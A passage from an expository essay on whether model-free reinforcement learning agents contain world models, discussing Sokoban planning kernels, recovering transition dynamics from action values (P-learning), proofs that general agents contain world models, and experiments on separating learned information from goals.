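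Once a box has a route, kernels copy it into the agent-movement channels with a shift of one square. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it, so the "agent down" map is the "box down" map moved up by one. The agent channels then extend their own paths to connect the agent to the box. This fits the earlier finding that editing the agent's directions has little effect in ordinary levels. After each move, the new image of the board cancels the arrow the agent just followed.

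### Part of a transition model

In the title of the 2025 version, the researchers say they found a transition model, but in the conference abstract they say only "part of a learned transition model". They use the term for the component of a search algorithm that determines which states each action can reach. Their evidence is that the forward kernel for "right" puts activation on the square to the right, where a pushed box would land, and the kernel for "down" puts it on the square below. The weights therefore encode the change in position that each move produces.

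If s is the position of one box, a kernel can express a transition function only in the form

P(s′ | s, a) = Kₐ(s′ − s)

K for "right" is 1 when s′ is one square to the right of s, and 0 otherwise. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) had already described a network designed this way, with a channel for each action and kernel weights that stand for discounted transition probabilities. DRC has no such built-in component, so its kernels took on this role through training on reward.

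The formula is also limited because K depends only on the difference between the two positions. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) explains that convolutional transition probabilities are the same everywhere on the map, so they can't represent a wall that blocks one particular square. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) found that a value iteration network never completely learns to rule out forbidden moves and often gets stuck. DRC partly makes up for this limit with the negative values at walls.

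A full transition model of Sokoban would take the whole board and an action and return the next board. It would include the rules that the agent has to stand on the opposite side of a box to push it and can't push two boxes at once, and it would show how moving one box changes what is possible for the others. DRC has no unified record of the state, and it plans for each box separately. Its plan-extension kernels don't contain these rules, though it may handle some of them elsewhere, since it solves almost all levels of ordinary difficulty.

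The information in the kernels meets the definition of transition knowledge because it covers all four directions and applies on every square, whatever the agent does. In the 20 × 20 level, the network extended a path into a wall and marked it as bad without the agent ever trying that push. This is stronger evidence of transition knowledge than any probe of DRC has given, although it concerns only one box and one step at a time.

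It is unclear whether the kernels describe the rules of the game or the shape of good routes. The slides describe them as "Kernels encoding how to update plan", which is not quite the same as how to update the board. The kernels also have stronger weights for straight lines. The rules let a box turn whenever the agent can get behind it, but turning takes extra steps, so a preference for straight lines reflects the number of steps as well as what the rules allow. Retraining the network on a version of Sokoban with a changed rule, such as boxes that slide two squares, would help to separate the two explanations. If the kernels encode the rules, their weights should change to match the new one.

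### Larger boards and other networks

If the kernels build the plan, strengthening them should help when plans don't extend far enough. DRC was trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its path activations fade after 10 to 15 squares. It solves the level with the blocked branch at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by a constant, without further training, the network solved the 40 × 40 version.

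Their main text gives the scaling constant as 1.4, but the appendix that describes the experiment gives 1.2. The appendix also shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere change chaotically. If each extension multiplies an activation by 0.85, the activation falls to about 0.09 of its original strength after 15 squares. Scaling by 1.2 raises the factor to 1.02, so the path no longer fades. Scaling by 1.4 raises it to 1.19, so activations keep growing until something caps them. The researchers scaled all the kernels that carry the hidden state forward, and scaling only those of the path channels worked less well. The result therefore supports their account of why large levels fail, but doesn't isolate the plan-extension kernels as the cause.

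They also trained four more DRC networks from different random starting weights and labelled the channels automatically, by how well each one predicted later moves. On the original network, this method found the box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%, so its labels are approximate. Each new network had between 28 and 36 channels for box or agent movement, some long-term. All four had similar extension kernels on average, and most of the networks showed the winner-takes-all pattern. In the original network, that pattern appeared after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

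These networks share one design, so they give little evidence about other kinds of agent. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, 2026) trained related Sokoban agents that run their layers only once per move. Probes for the agent's directions initially found a more complete plan in a four-layer network than in a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves. Plans can therefore grow over time without DRC's three ticks, though nobody has traced the weights of these agents.

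### What the analysis leaves out

The kernels with the clear pattern are averages. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels connecting the "box down" channels, many had the expected pattern but most did not. The account describes the kernels' combined effect, and individual weights may have other roles.

The role of the 21 unlabelled channels is also unclear. The researchers say these channels are not very useful in general but sometimes matter, apparently more on difficult levels. They call them *heuristics* because they guess that the channels influence which path the network chooses. The researchers also can't yet explain why paths head towards boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares instead of spreading in every direction.

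In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues. The teams recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They were better at probing for the plan than at explaining how it forms or intervening to change it, and they missed that the network plans from both ends.

Two behaviors of DRC also remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second, and returns to the first. This shortens the agent's walk, but the researchers don't know what makes it switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change which plan the network chooses, even when the change doesn't affect the best solution.

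## Recovering the environment's dynamics from action values

Taufeeque and colleagues had to trace the weights of one network to find the transition knowledge in its kernels. A Q-learning agent outputs its action values, which anyone can read without looking inside the network. The narrow fusion claim rules out recovering the transition function from a single value, but not from all the values together, especially if the agent has learned to pursue several goals.

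### A maze with one goal

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start with a maze that gives a reward only at the goal. The best value of a square is γᵈ, where d is the length of the shortest path to the goal. (In Sutton and Barto's maze the exponent is one lower, because the reward comes with the final move.)

Suppose someone has the agent's action values but no map of the maze. From the value of moving up from a certain square, they can work out that the move leads to a square five steps from the goal. This identifies the destination if the maze has only one such square, but if it has three, the move could lead to any of them.

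Transition functions that produce the same values are *value equivalent*. Value equivalence does not hurt the agent, but it is the main obstacle to recovering the dynamics from the values.

### The Bellman equation in reverse

Letcher and colleagues turn the Bellman equation around, treating the values as known and the transition probabilities as unknown. They write it as

Q_g(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) M_g(s′), where M_g(s′) = r_g(s′) + γ V_g(s′)

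Here g is a goal, and its reward function r_g gives the reward for arriving in a state. M_g(s′) is the total worth of arriving in s′ under that goal, which I call the *score* of s′. We can calculate every score from the agent's action values, its policy, the rewards and the discount factor. The only unknowns left are the transition probabilities P, and the equation is linear in them. P does not depend on the goal, so each extra goal adds another equation in the same unknowns.

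Suppose an action can lead to three states, X, Y and Z, with scores 1, 2 and 3, and the action's value is 2. The action might always lead to Y, or it might lead to X or Z with equal probability, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Any mixture of these two possibilities also gives a value of 2.

If the environment is known to be deterministic, one of the three probabilities must be 1 and the others 0, so the action must lead to Y. This works only because the scores differ. If Y and Z both had a score of 2, the action's value would be the same whichever one it led to, as with two squares at the same distance from the goal of the maze.

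Suppose we add a second goal, under which X, Y and Z have scores 0, 1 and 0. The action's value for this goal is the probability of reaching Y. If this value is 1, the action always leads to Y. If it is 0, the action leads to X or Z, and the value of 2 for the original goal means that X and Z are equally likely. Two goals are enough to find the three probabilities because the probabilities must also sum to 1, which gives a third equation.

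### How many goals are enough

For deterministic environments with finitely many states, Letcher and colleagues prove that one goal is enough for almost every reward function. "Almost every" means that if each state's reward is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that two states have the same score is zero. The maze is an exception because its reward is 0 everywhere but the goal. Adding a little random noise to the reward of every square removes the ties in score.

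Trained agents have inexact action values, but recovery can still be perfect if the errors are small enough. The proof requires the error to be below Δ / (2(1 + γm)), where Δ is the smallest difference between any two states' scores, γ is the discount factor, and m is the number of actions. (The theorem as printed multiplies by 1 + γm instead of dividing, which seems to be a mistake.) With four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the error has to be below about a tenth of Δ.

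When transitions can be random, the guarantee requires as many goals as there are states. In Sutton and Barto's maze, an agent trained on 47 goals, one per square, would have 47 × 188 = 8,836 action values, as many as there are transition probabilities. If the discount factor is 0, these values are the transition probabilities, because each value is then the chance that an action reaches a goal on the next step.

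With a larger discount factor, the values also depend on what happens later, but the equations still have a single solution for almost every choice of rewards. When each goal rewards a single state, the solution is unique at all but a finite number of discount factors. Letcher and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the only exception is a discount factor of 1/√2.

Many environments lie between these cases, because an action can lead to only a few states. If an action has at most N possible next states and the outsider knows which ones they are, N − 1 goals are enough for almost every choice of rewards. If the outsider doesn't know which ones they are, 2N − 1 goals are enough.

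Letcher and colleagues prove that extra discount factors or policies can't in general replace the extra goals, even though each gives a new set of values for the same reward. Let X, Y and Z be dead ends in which the agent stays forever and collects a reward of 1, 2 or 3 at every step. Their scores are these rewards divided by 1 − γ, which gives 2, 4 and 6 at γ = 0.5, and 10, 20 and 30 at γ = 0.9. An action that always leads to Y has the values 4 and 20, and so does an action that leads to X or Z with equal chance. Changing the discount factor multiplies all three scores by the same number, and changing the policy leaves them the same because no action has any effect in a dead end, so neither change can distinguish the two actions.

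### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues call their method for solving these equations *P-learning*. Q-learning adjusts values to fit an environment, whereas P-learning adjusts a model of the environment to fit the values of a trained agent. One update works as follows:

1. Pick a state, an action and a goal.
2. Let the candidate model predict the next state.
3. Use the agent's values to calculate the score of that next state, and compare it with the agent's value for the action.
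4. Change the model to reduce the difference.

The agent's values stay fixed, and no step requires new experience of the environment.

If several models fit the values, the one recovered depends on where the procedure starts. Letcher and colleagues prove that the version with a table of probabilities converges to the solution closest to its starting guess. Suppose that guess gives X, Y and Z a probability of one third each, their scores under the only goal are 1, 2 and 3, and the action's value is 2. The average score is already 2, so the procedure would never change the guess, and the resulting "model" would come entirely from it.

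The researchers tested recovery of the dynamics in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open squares divided into four rooms. They trained Q-learning agents in three variants and used the recovered model to plan for two new tasks, including reaching a target without stepping on a square that ends the episode.

| Variant | What a move does | Training goals | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Moves one square in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
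| Windy | Goes in the chosen direction half the time, and to either side a quarter of the time each | 4 | Within about 1% of the best return |
| Teleporting | Deterministic, except that four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of the best return |

The method had some help in reaching these small numbers of goals. In the deterministic variant, the researchers added random noise to the reward, following the recommendation in the theorem. In the windy variant, they built in the constraint that a move can end only on the current square or one of its four neighbours, which leaves five unknowns for each action instead of 68. In these small worlds, they also solved the equations directly instead of using step-by-step updates.

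The teleporting variant is the most surprising, because the theorem guarantees recovery only with 68 goals. One likely reason is that most of its moves are still deterministic, so the requirement that probabilities can't be negative rules out many other possible dynamics. For example, with scores of 1, 2 and 3, a value of 3 can only mean that the action always leads to Z, the state that scores 3.

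### Accurate models from inaccurate values

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its state includes the joints' angles and speeds, which vary continuously, so the theorems for finite environments don't apply. When each goal rewards the agent for coming within a fixed distance of a point, the guarantee requires the goals to cover the whole state space. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on only four goals, each a position for the arm's fingertip.

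The agents' action values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57 (always predicting the average gives 1 on the usual scale). The model recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside this model for three goals the agents had never pursued: a fingertip position twice as far out, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. All three policies came close to the best possible return in the real simulator.

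An accurate model can come from inaccurate action values. Away from the goal the reward is 0, so in a deterministic environment the Bellman equation reduces to Q(s, a) = γV(s′). If every value is too high by the same factor, the equation still holds for the same next state. The recovery therefore depends more on whether the values are consistent with each other than on whether each is correct, though I don't know how much of the result this explains.

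The error of 0.00012 also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The model predicts the change from the current state, and it starts out predicting almost no change. An arm moves little in a single step, so even a model that always predicted no movement could have a low error. Such a model would be useless for planning, so the results on new goals are much better evidence for the method than the error is.

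In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, Letcher and colleagues compared an agent trained on four positions with one trained on four speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as a sign that agents with different goals can encode nearly the same model. But the two models also share most of their error, some of which could come from using the same extraction procedure for both.

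Across 42 Reacher network designs of different sizes, agents that earned more reward almost always had more accurate models. The rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98. The theory predicts this if better agents have more accurate action values.

### World models in the choices of competent agents

Some agents have a policy but no action values to read. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices also determine the transition function to within a bounded error. They call this approximation a world model.

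The goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent can choose between two tasks:

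- Take action a now, then try a in s ten times and reach s′ at most k times.
- Take some other action b now, then try a in s ten times and reach s′ more than k times.

The agent's first move reveals which task it has chosen. If the probability of success P is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes in ten attempts is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than k" when k is 2 or less and "at most k" when k is 3 or more. The switch at k = 3 gives the estimate 3/10 = 0.3.

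A worse agent gives a blurrier answer. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent could take either bet when k is 2 or 3, so the switch could come at 2, 3 or 4. More tries make the estimate sharper. For a deterministic agent, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and at most about 0.007 at a depth of 10,001.

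Letcher and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent whose goals concern only the next step put no limits on the transition probabilities. A choice shows only which of two options is better, whereas the action values of a one-step agent with a goal for each state are the probabilities themselves. This also explains why the policy theorem needs so many more goals. They estimate the number as depth × states² × actions, which for FourRooms at a depth of 100 is about 1.8 million goals, compared with 68 for values.

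Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error still fell as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts for a competent agent. They conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because any agent that can handle many long tasks has learned a model, whether or not its designers built one in.

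### Extensions and objections

The theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent chooses at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because tossing a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half of the best possible chance and reveals nothing about the dynamics. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents, in which the agent chooses between reaching s′ on all of r tries and missing it on all of some other number of tries.

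The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. It covers even an environment where every state looks the same, so an agent could never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the proof's goals have no time limit, so after its first move the agent can act at random and still do as well as possible. It only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed. The goals also refer to true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in that environment could be optimal without its choices depending on the transition probabilities. The theorem might also be false if agents were penalized for taking too long.

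The original proof has this weakness too. A bet on the number of successes in ten tries is close to a direct question about the probability, so a good answer unsurprisingly reveals it. The theorem is most interesting if agents that are good at ordinary tasks are also good at bets like these, which is an empirical question. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, avoid part of the problem. They assume that the environment can be reset, and they recover a model of what the agent will observe next, not of the hidden states.

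Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is good at everything. They prove that if a deterministic agent is not optimal and considers only the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse. Requiring a single failure rate below 1 for goals of every depth therefore excludes all such agents. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the depth in advance, let the agent use its whole history, and need only a small set of goals for each transition in their proof. But it suggests that a uniform guarantee describes real agents poorly, since they are usually good at some things and bad at others.

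Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time instead. If the agent does well on bets about a transition, its choices give an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, whatever it does elsewhere. With P = 0.3, a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 0.05, their bound on the error is about 0.017, compared with 0.067 from Richens and colleagues' formula. A model built from the agent's choices can be wrong about transitions that haven't passed the check. Their main algorithm also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent in a known environment but can't discover the dynamics of an unknown one.

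### What an outsider needs, and what the agent does

P-learning requires the reward function for every goal, just as working out from lever A's value how likely it is to give juice requires knowing what juice is worth. It also requires the policy, the discount factor and a description of the possible states.

The agent must also have learned action values for suitable goals, which excludes most agents whose activations researchers have probed. OpenAI Five and DRC, for example, learned only a policy and a single value per state, for one reward function. A DQN does learn action values, and one reward function can be enough in a deterministic game. But nobody has shown that P-learning works on anything as large as an Atari game. The theorems of Letcher and colleagues also don't cover environments that the agent observes only partially.

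Recovering a model from an agent doesn't show that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that the policy encodes the dynamics, but not that the agent plans with them. In Letcher and colleagues' experiments, P-learning extracted the model, and a separate planner then solved the new tasks. The agent itself only compares action values, so if someone moved a wall in FourRooms after training, an agent trained on all 68 goals would keep following its old values until new experience corrected them.

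A network trained on many goals takes the current goal as an input and computes values for that goal. An outside observer can recover a transition probability by querying the network's values for many goals and solving the equations that relate them, but the agent never needs to do this calculation. The network's outputs across all its goals can therefore fully determine the dynamics even if a probe on its activations during any one task finds no trace of them.

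## Whether decoded information is separate from the agent's goal

Someone could accept every probing result so far and still hold that model-free agents fuse facts with goals. An argument from probing against the broad fusion claim needs four premises:

1. The agent's activations contain information about the world.
2. Training put it there, or at least put it in a form that later layers can use.
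3. The agent uses it to choose actions.
4. The agent holds it apart from its goal, so that the same information could serve another goal.

A good probe score supports only the first premise, while baselines test the second and interventions the third. The Sokoban agents pass all three tests, but the PPO agents in the Atari benchmark fail the comparison with an untrained network. Most probing studies don't test beyond the third premise, but someone who thinks the information and the goal are fused can accept the first three and deny only the last, that the information is separable from the goal. Millikan's chick meets the first three premises, with evolution in place of training, but it can use the information in the hen's call only to go to the food.

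"Separate from its values" has two readings. On the weaker one, information is separate if the agent's current values don't reveal it. The broad claim is false on this reading, because the T-Maze agents' memory held the treasure's location long before it affected any current value. On the stronger reading, the information must also be available for another goal. The T-Maze result doesn't show whether it was, since the networks may have kept the location in a form that helps only with the final turn.

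### Whether a decoded plan describes or directs

An arrow pointing left on a square of the Sokoban board predicts that the agent will push a box left from there. Philosophers say that descriptions and instructions differ in *direction of fit*, because a description should change to fit the world, whereas an instruction calls for a change in the world. The arrows act as both. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it, as a description should. When they edited the arrows, the agent usually took the marked route, as if following an instruction.

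An arrow may therefore also be a fused representation, but of a different kind from a cached value. A cached value combines facts about the world with how good outcomes are, while an arrow combines a prediction of the agent's behaviour with an instruction to behave that way. Intentions combine the same two things as arrows, and Millikan classifies them as both descriptive and directive.

Probe scores measure only how accurately a decoded plan describes what the agent will do, not whether the plan serves the agent's goal. In the long-corridor levels, an agent without time to think follows the first arrows in its plan and makes the level impossible to solve. A probe that reads these arrows still gets a perfect score, because its labels come from what the agent went on to do. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) argues that reward is the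 standard of success for representations in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm aims for a good policy and not a correct description. The paper mostly discusses agents with an explicit model, but by its standard these arrows are failures.

Ward requires that a directive state be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours. The box arrows in Sokoban seem to meet this requirement. To push a box left, the agent has to get to the box's right-hand side, which may take two steps in one level and a long walk around a wall in another. The same arrow works in both. The channels for the agent's next action always prompt one particular move, so they are only triggers.

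Ward admits that this test depends on how finely one divides up behaviour. Someone could argue that a heart, too, has several ways of moving blood because it can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. One reply Ward suggests is to count two behaviours as different only if the system that receives the signal treats them differently. In DRC, the box arrows feed into channels for the agent's own path, which hold a different pattern for each walk, so the division does not depend on an observer's choice.

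Philosophers who model representations as signals between a sender and a receiver call a signal more directive the more tightly it fixes the receiver's action. This would reverse the ranking, making the next-action channels the most directive and the box arrows partly descriptive. Ward objects that these philosophers assume a signal is a representation and ask only what kind it is. On both accounts, the box arrows are at least partly directive, and so not a neutral record that an agent with another goal could consult.

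### Channels that look purely descriptive

A critic of fusion can reply that DRC has entity channels as well as the arrows. These channels mainly mark targets, and the location of a target, like that of a wall or a box, does not depend on what the agent intends to do.

These channels add little to the argument, although they look descriptive. The image of the board enters every layer at every tick, so a channel that marks the targets mostly repeats the input, which takes little learning. The arrows take a lot of learning, but they point towards the agent's own goal. Even the descriptive channels are mostly related to the goal, since most of them mark the squares where boxes earn points. Walls have no labelled group of their own, and obstacles show up as negative activations in the path channels.

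The kernels that extend the routes are a better candidate for information that is both learned and separable. The same weights built routes in all 900,000 training levels, wherever the targets were, so the information they encode about how boxes move is separate from the targets' locations. But the agent was rewarded for the same thing in every level, so this information may still depend on what the agent is rewarded for.

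### A value that seems to come from a plan

The value output is the obvious place to look for fusion in the Sokoban agent. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this number from DRC's activations and scored them by R²:

| What the probe reads | R², range over layers |
|---|---|
| All the activations in a layer | 97.7–99.7% |
| Each channel's average over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
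| The activations for one square | 41.0–79.2% |

Averaging a channel discards the positions of its activations and keeps only their total. If a path channel has the value 1 on 15 of the board's 100 squares and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.15, so a weighted sum of such averages can count squares. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes were probably counting the squares that the agent would still step on, which would almost fully determine the value. This is plausible for levels that the agent will solve, because the value then depends mostly on the length of the remaining route. With their discount factor of 0.97, the 10-point bonus for finishing a level is worth about 5.4 from 20 steps away and about 3.0 from 40, and each step also reduces the reward by 0.1.

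If this is right, DRC works out a route and then condenses it into a number, whereas an animal with a cached value stores the number so that it never has to work out the route. The fused value would then be the last step of a computation whose earlier steps are much easier to take apart. If the penalty for each step doubled, the count of squares would still be correct and only its weight would have to change, much as the probability that lever A gives juice stays the same when the worth of juice changes.

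The evidence for this is indirect. The critic computes the value from the last layer in only two steps, so a linear probe on that whole layer was always likely to do well. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked by eye for signs that the single-square probe was picking up the values of rival plans, and found none. A more direct test would be to edit the arrows so the agent's route is ten steps longer, and see whether the value output falls by the right amount.

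The arrows may also combine several pieces of information into one number. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* compares their activations to action values, although the activations don't shrink as the route gets longer. A low activation for "right" could come from a wall further along or from a stronger rival direction, and the activation alone isn't enough to tell which, just as the 5 for lever A could come from several combinations of probability and worth.

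### Redirecting a maze agent

Another way to test for separability is to change an agent's goal by intervening inside its network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, with a network that receives an image of a maze and outputs move probabilities. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

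A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that track the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with activations from another maze and looked at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The agent's most probable move there changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They then set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value at a spot they chose, and the agent often walked there and ignored the real cheese.

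This is evidence that the network's information about the maze can be separated from the agent's goal. The edit changed only the destination, and without retraining, the rest of the network used what it had computed about the maze to guide the agent around the walls to a place it would not otherwise have chosen.

The edits controlled the agent only partially, though. Mini and colleagues scored each edit by the typical probability of a move along the direct path to the chosen square. On 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. At 0.647 per move, the agent would complete a ten-move path without a detour only about 1.3% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it. The edits also worked less well for squares further from the route to the top-right corner, so the agent kept some of its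 old tendency to head for that corner.

The edit also imitates the variation in training, where the cheese was in a different place in each maze. It moves the cheese without changing its value. In the two-lever example, this would be like moving the juice to lever B, whereas devaluation spoils the juice.

### A memory that serves the return trip

A navigation experiment comes closer to giving stored information a new use. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent agents with a version of PPO to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents sense only their own movement, but they reached the goal in about 95% of attempts in houses they had never visited.

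After an agent had walked from a start S to a target T, the researchers copied its memory (its final hidden state) into a second agent and placed that agent back at S. The second agent's paths were 85.0% as efficient as the shortest path, against 62.9% for the first agent. This gap overstates what the memory contributed, because the second agent had its own training. A fairer comparison is with second agents that received an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network, which scored 13 points lower than those with the trained memory. The trained memory helped just as much on the trip from T back to S, although the first agent had never been rewarded for reaching S.

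The first agent's memory therefore held information that could help an agent reach a different destination. But the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories, so this doesn't show that the first agent could have made the return trip equally well. The memory was also selective. A network trained to recover the agent's past positions was less accurate for positions on detours, which Wijmans and colleagues describe as forgetting. The memory would presumably be less useful for reaching a goal in a room that the agent had visited only on a detour.

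### Changing the reward

In the strictest tests, researchers change what earns reward after training. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQNs to reach one square of a small maze, using an image of the agent's position. They froze the layers that process the image, attached an untrained value network, and trained it separately for each of 173 possible goal squares. If the frozen layers described the maze independently of the old goal, the new network should have learned faster than a DQN starting from scratch.

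With standard units, the frozen layers helped when the new goal was near the old one. For distant goals they were much worse than starting from scratch, and almost as bad as feeding the raw image to the small value network. One possible reason is that squares equally far from the old goal have the same value, so the network didn't have to distinguish them for the old goal, but does for a distant one.

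However, sparser layers, whose units split each feature into 20 ranges and activate only a few at a time, helped with nearly all the goals. This kind of fusion therefore depends partly on the design of the network. Even these agents needed up to 100,000 steps of new experience to learn each goal. The frozen layers supplied a usable description of where the agent was, but the new value network had to relearn the value of moving from there.

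An agent that stores transitions separately from rewards has an advantage when the rewards change. In *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation* (2018), a maze's rewards of +1 and −1 swapped places after 200,000 steps. An agent that kept separate statistics for rewards and transitions recovered quickly. Two model-free agents, one an improved DQN, adapted more slowly when they had a larger replay memory, presumably because it held outdated rewards for longer. Memory size made little difference to the agent with separate statistics.

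An explicit world model doesn't guarantee that information is separate from the agent's goal either. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, point out that the internal states of learned models are generally tied to the training task. Their model predicts reward from only a few symbolic parts of its state, and can adapt to new rewards defined on those parts without further experience. MuZero learns its internal states only from policy, value and reward, and has no such restriction.

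One model-free agent did adapt to new rewards with its weights frozen. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a recurrent network with an actor-critic method on a two-step task. The first step has two actions, and each leads to its usual state 75% of the time and to the other action's usual state 25% of the time. One state pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and the state that pays out more often changes from episode to episode. Suppose the agent takes action 2, lands by chance in the state that action 1 usually leads to, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner would repeat action 2. An agent that uses the transition probabilities would switch to action 1, which has a 0.70 chance of reward, against 0.30 for action 2. The trained network behaved like the second agent.

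The paper notes that other interpretations are possible. The transition probabilities never changed, and the rewards had only two possible arrangements. The network could have learned to recognise the current arrangement and stored a good action for each, without combining transitions and rewards when it chose. It had met this kind of change many times in training, like the lever agent that can see a gauge of the juice's worth.

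The other experiments follow the same pattern. The maze agent and the blind agents trained on many destinations, and both could apply some of what they had learned to new ones. The DQNs with standard units trained on one goal, and their features failed on distant goals. The two-lever example gives a reason to expect this, since training does not push a network to represent worth separately when that worth is fixed.

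### A devaluation test for a deep agent

A decisive test would change the value of an outcome whose value was constant throughout training, without letting the agent learn the new value in the test situations. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a revaluation experiment with three phases (learning, relearning and test) that could be adapted to Sokoban.

Suppose each level has one box, a red target and a blue target. Both targets give the same reward, and an early push decides which one the box can reach. After training, the agent spends the relearning phase in tiny rooms where a box already stands beside a red target, and pushing the box onto the target now loses the agent a point. The agent then returns to full levels with its weights frozen.

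An agent with separate transition knowledge should head for the blue target from the first push, whereas one that has only changed its response to the scenes in the tiny rooms should push the box up to the red target and stop before the last push. DRC might well pass this test because it builds routes backward from targets. If relearning stopped the network from starting routes at red targets, the long routes to them would never form.

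The test needs controls because a network shares its weights across situations, so relearning could make the agent avoid anything red. Some levels should have a red target beside the best route to a blue one, and the agent should still take that route. Performance in levels with only blue targets should stay the same. A second version would change a rule in the tiny rooms instead of a reward, such as making boxes slide on certain squares, to test whether the agent applies the new rule to its longer routes.

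As with the overtrained rats, a failure would show only that the agent doesn't use separate information. To test whether the agent has that information anyway, researchers could give its activations to a second network learning the new goal, as Wijmans and colleagues did. If the information is there, this network should learn faster than one given an untrained agent's activations. Letcher and colleagues got a similar result using action values instead of activations. They recovered a model from the agent's action values, and policies trained in that model did well on goals of a type the agent had never had.

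### Whether the claim was only ever about the output

A defender of fusion can correctly reply that the claim was only about the value, not the layers that compute it. Daw and colleagues described a cached number that is divorced from its outcomes, and nothing a probe finds in an earlier layer puts the outcomes back into that number. This narrow claim survives completely, including its prediction that an agent choosing by such numbers will fail a devaluation test if it gets no sign that the outcome has lost value, however much information its hidden layers contain.

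But this defence gives up the conclusion that made fusion interesting, that model-free training leaves an agent with no knowledge of its environment beyond what its rewards have taught it to prefer. The narrow claim also explains little about how an agent like DRC acts, because DRC's moves come from a separate policy output that depends on the decoded routes. The fusion of facts and reward in the value output doesn't show whether the network would still compute those routes if the agent's goal changed.
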